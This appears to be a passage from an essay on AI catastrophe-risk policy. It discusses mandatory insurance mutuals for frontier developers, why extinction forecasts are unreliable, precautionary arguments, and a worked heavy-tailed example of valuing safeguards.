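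*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes acting before a disaster by requiring the few most advanced AI developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The developers could form a mutual, as American nuclear plant operators did. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurance companies offer cover jointly. A developer would not be allowed to set up its own insurer, because nobody outside the company would then have a financial reason to check its safety.

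Such a mutual would have only a handful of members with similar technology, so it could not diversify much. Its main benefit would be that each developer would have to pay for the others' accidents and so would want them to be careful. That works even if nobody knows the right premium. But the mutual might be unable to pay after a catastrophe, and Anthropic has told investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of insurance.

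A lack of insurance could also make a disaster worse. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. They point to the months after the September 11 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance delayed construction and grounded aircraft.

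An insurer may refuse to cover a risk because it expects large losses, because it can't estimate them, or because it doesn't want many clients to make claims at once. Investors and regulators therefore can't infer from a refusal alone that the risk is high.

### What follows if nobody can estimate the risk

Insurers can avoid this uncertainty by declining to sell coverage, but governments can't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, because there is no set of similar past events for calculating this probability and no reliable theory for deducing it. By contrast, scientists can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones using well-understood physics.

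Only personal judgment remains as a basis for estimating AI risk, and judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. Participants discussed their forecasts for months, with money for those who persuaded others, but few changed their minds.

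Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't show which forecasters to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

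These numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in 100. A test of only rare events would be much faster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, about ten would happen if the forecasts were right, but almost certainly none will. So we can, in general, detect when someone exaggerates rare risks. But nobody can assemble 1,000 events that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection still holds for the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize.

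Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such forecasts. This conclusion also depends on their belief that a state may not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. They therefore examine at length why forecasts may be too high and set aside why they may be too low.

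They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that this claim can't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts. The claim needs separate evidence about the effects of restrictions.

Taleb and his co-authors start from the same uncertainty and conclude that a possibility of ruin calls for precaution, with the burden of proof on those who create the danger. Their conclusion depends on the premise that no gain can make up for ruin, because nobody is left to enjoy it. The argument is stronger when the risk is repeated. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, however much it benefits in the meantime.

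Taleb and his co-authors reserve this advice for harms that can multiply through a whole system, so applying it to AI also requires evidence that AI failures could spread that way. It further assumes that restricting AI would not increase some other risk of ruin, for instance by delaying a defense against epidemics.

If nobody can estimate a probability, the available evidence is compatible with both high and low values. The lack of a reliable number therefore doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible or treating disaster as likely. People who hold these two views disagree mainly about whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the risk, and about who should have to prove their case. Better statistics alone would not settle those disagreements.

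A government can also act on the whole range of plausible values. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that are compatible with many estimates and useful even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their essay asks that policies also be useful if the risk is high. For example, suppose that in the invented case of 500 incidents a year, a safeguard would halve the rate of losses above $100 billion, and that no loss can exceed $10 trillion.

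| Tail exponent | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $86 billion |
| 1 | $1.4 billion |
| 1.5 | $2.2 million |

A safeguard that costs $1 million a year is worth buying in every row. To decide whether to buy a more expensive one, the government must also judge how much weight each row deserves. The upper limit on losses matters too, as it did in the debate over the dismal theorem. If the limit were $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the saving in the first row would fall from $86 billion to about $34 billion.

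But the government doesn't need to know the exponent exactly. With the $10 trillion limit, a safeguard that costs $10 billion a year is worth buying if the weight on α = 0.7 should be more than about 12%. An analyst who began with equal weights would still give α = 0.7 a weight of 19% after five years without a $100 billion loss.
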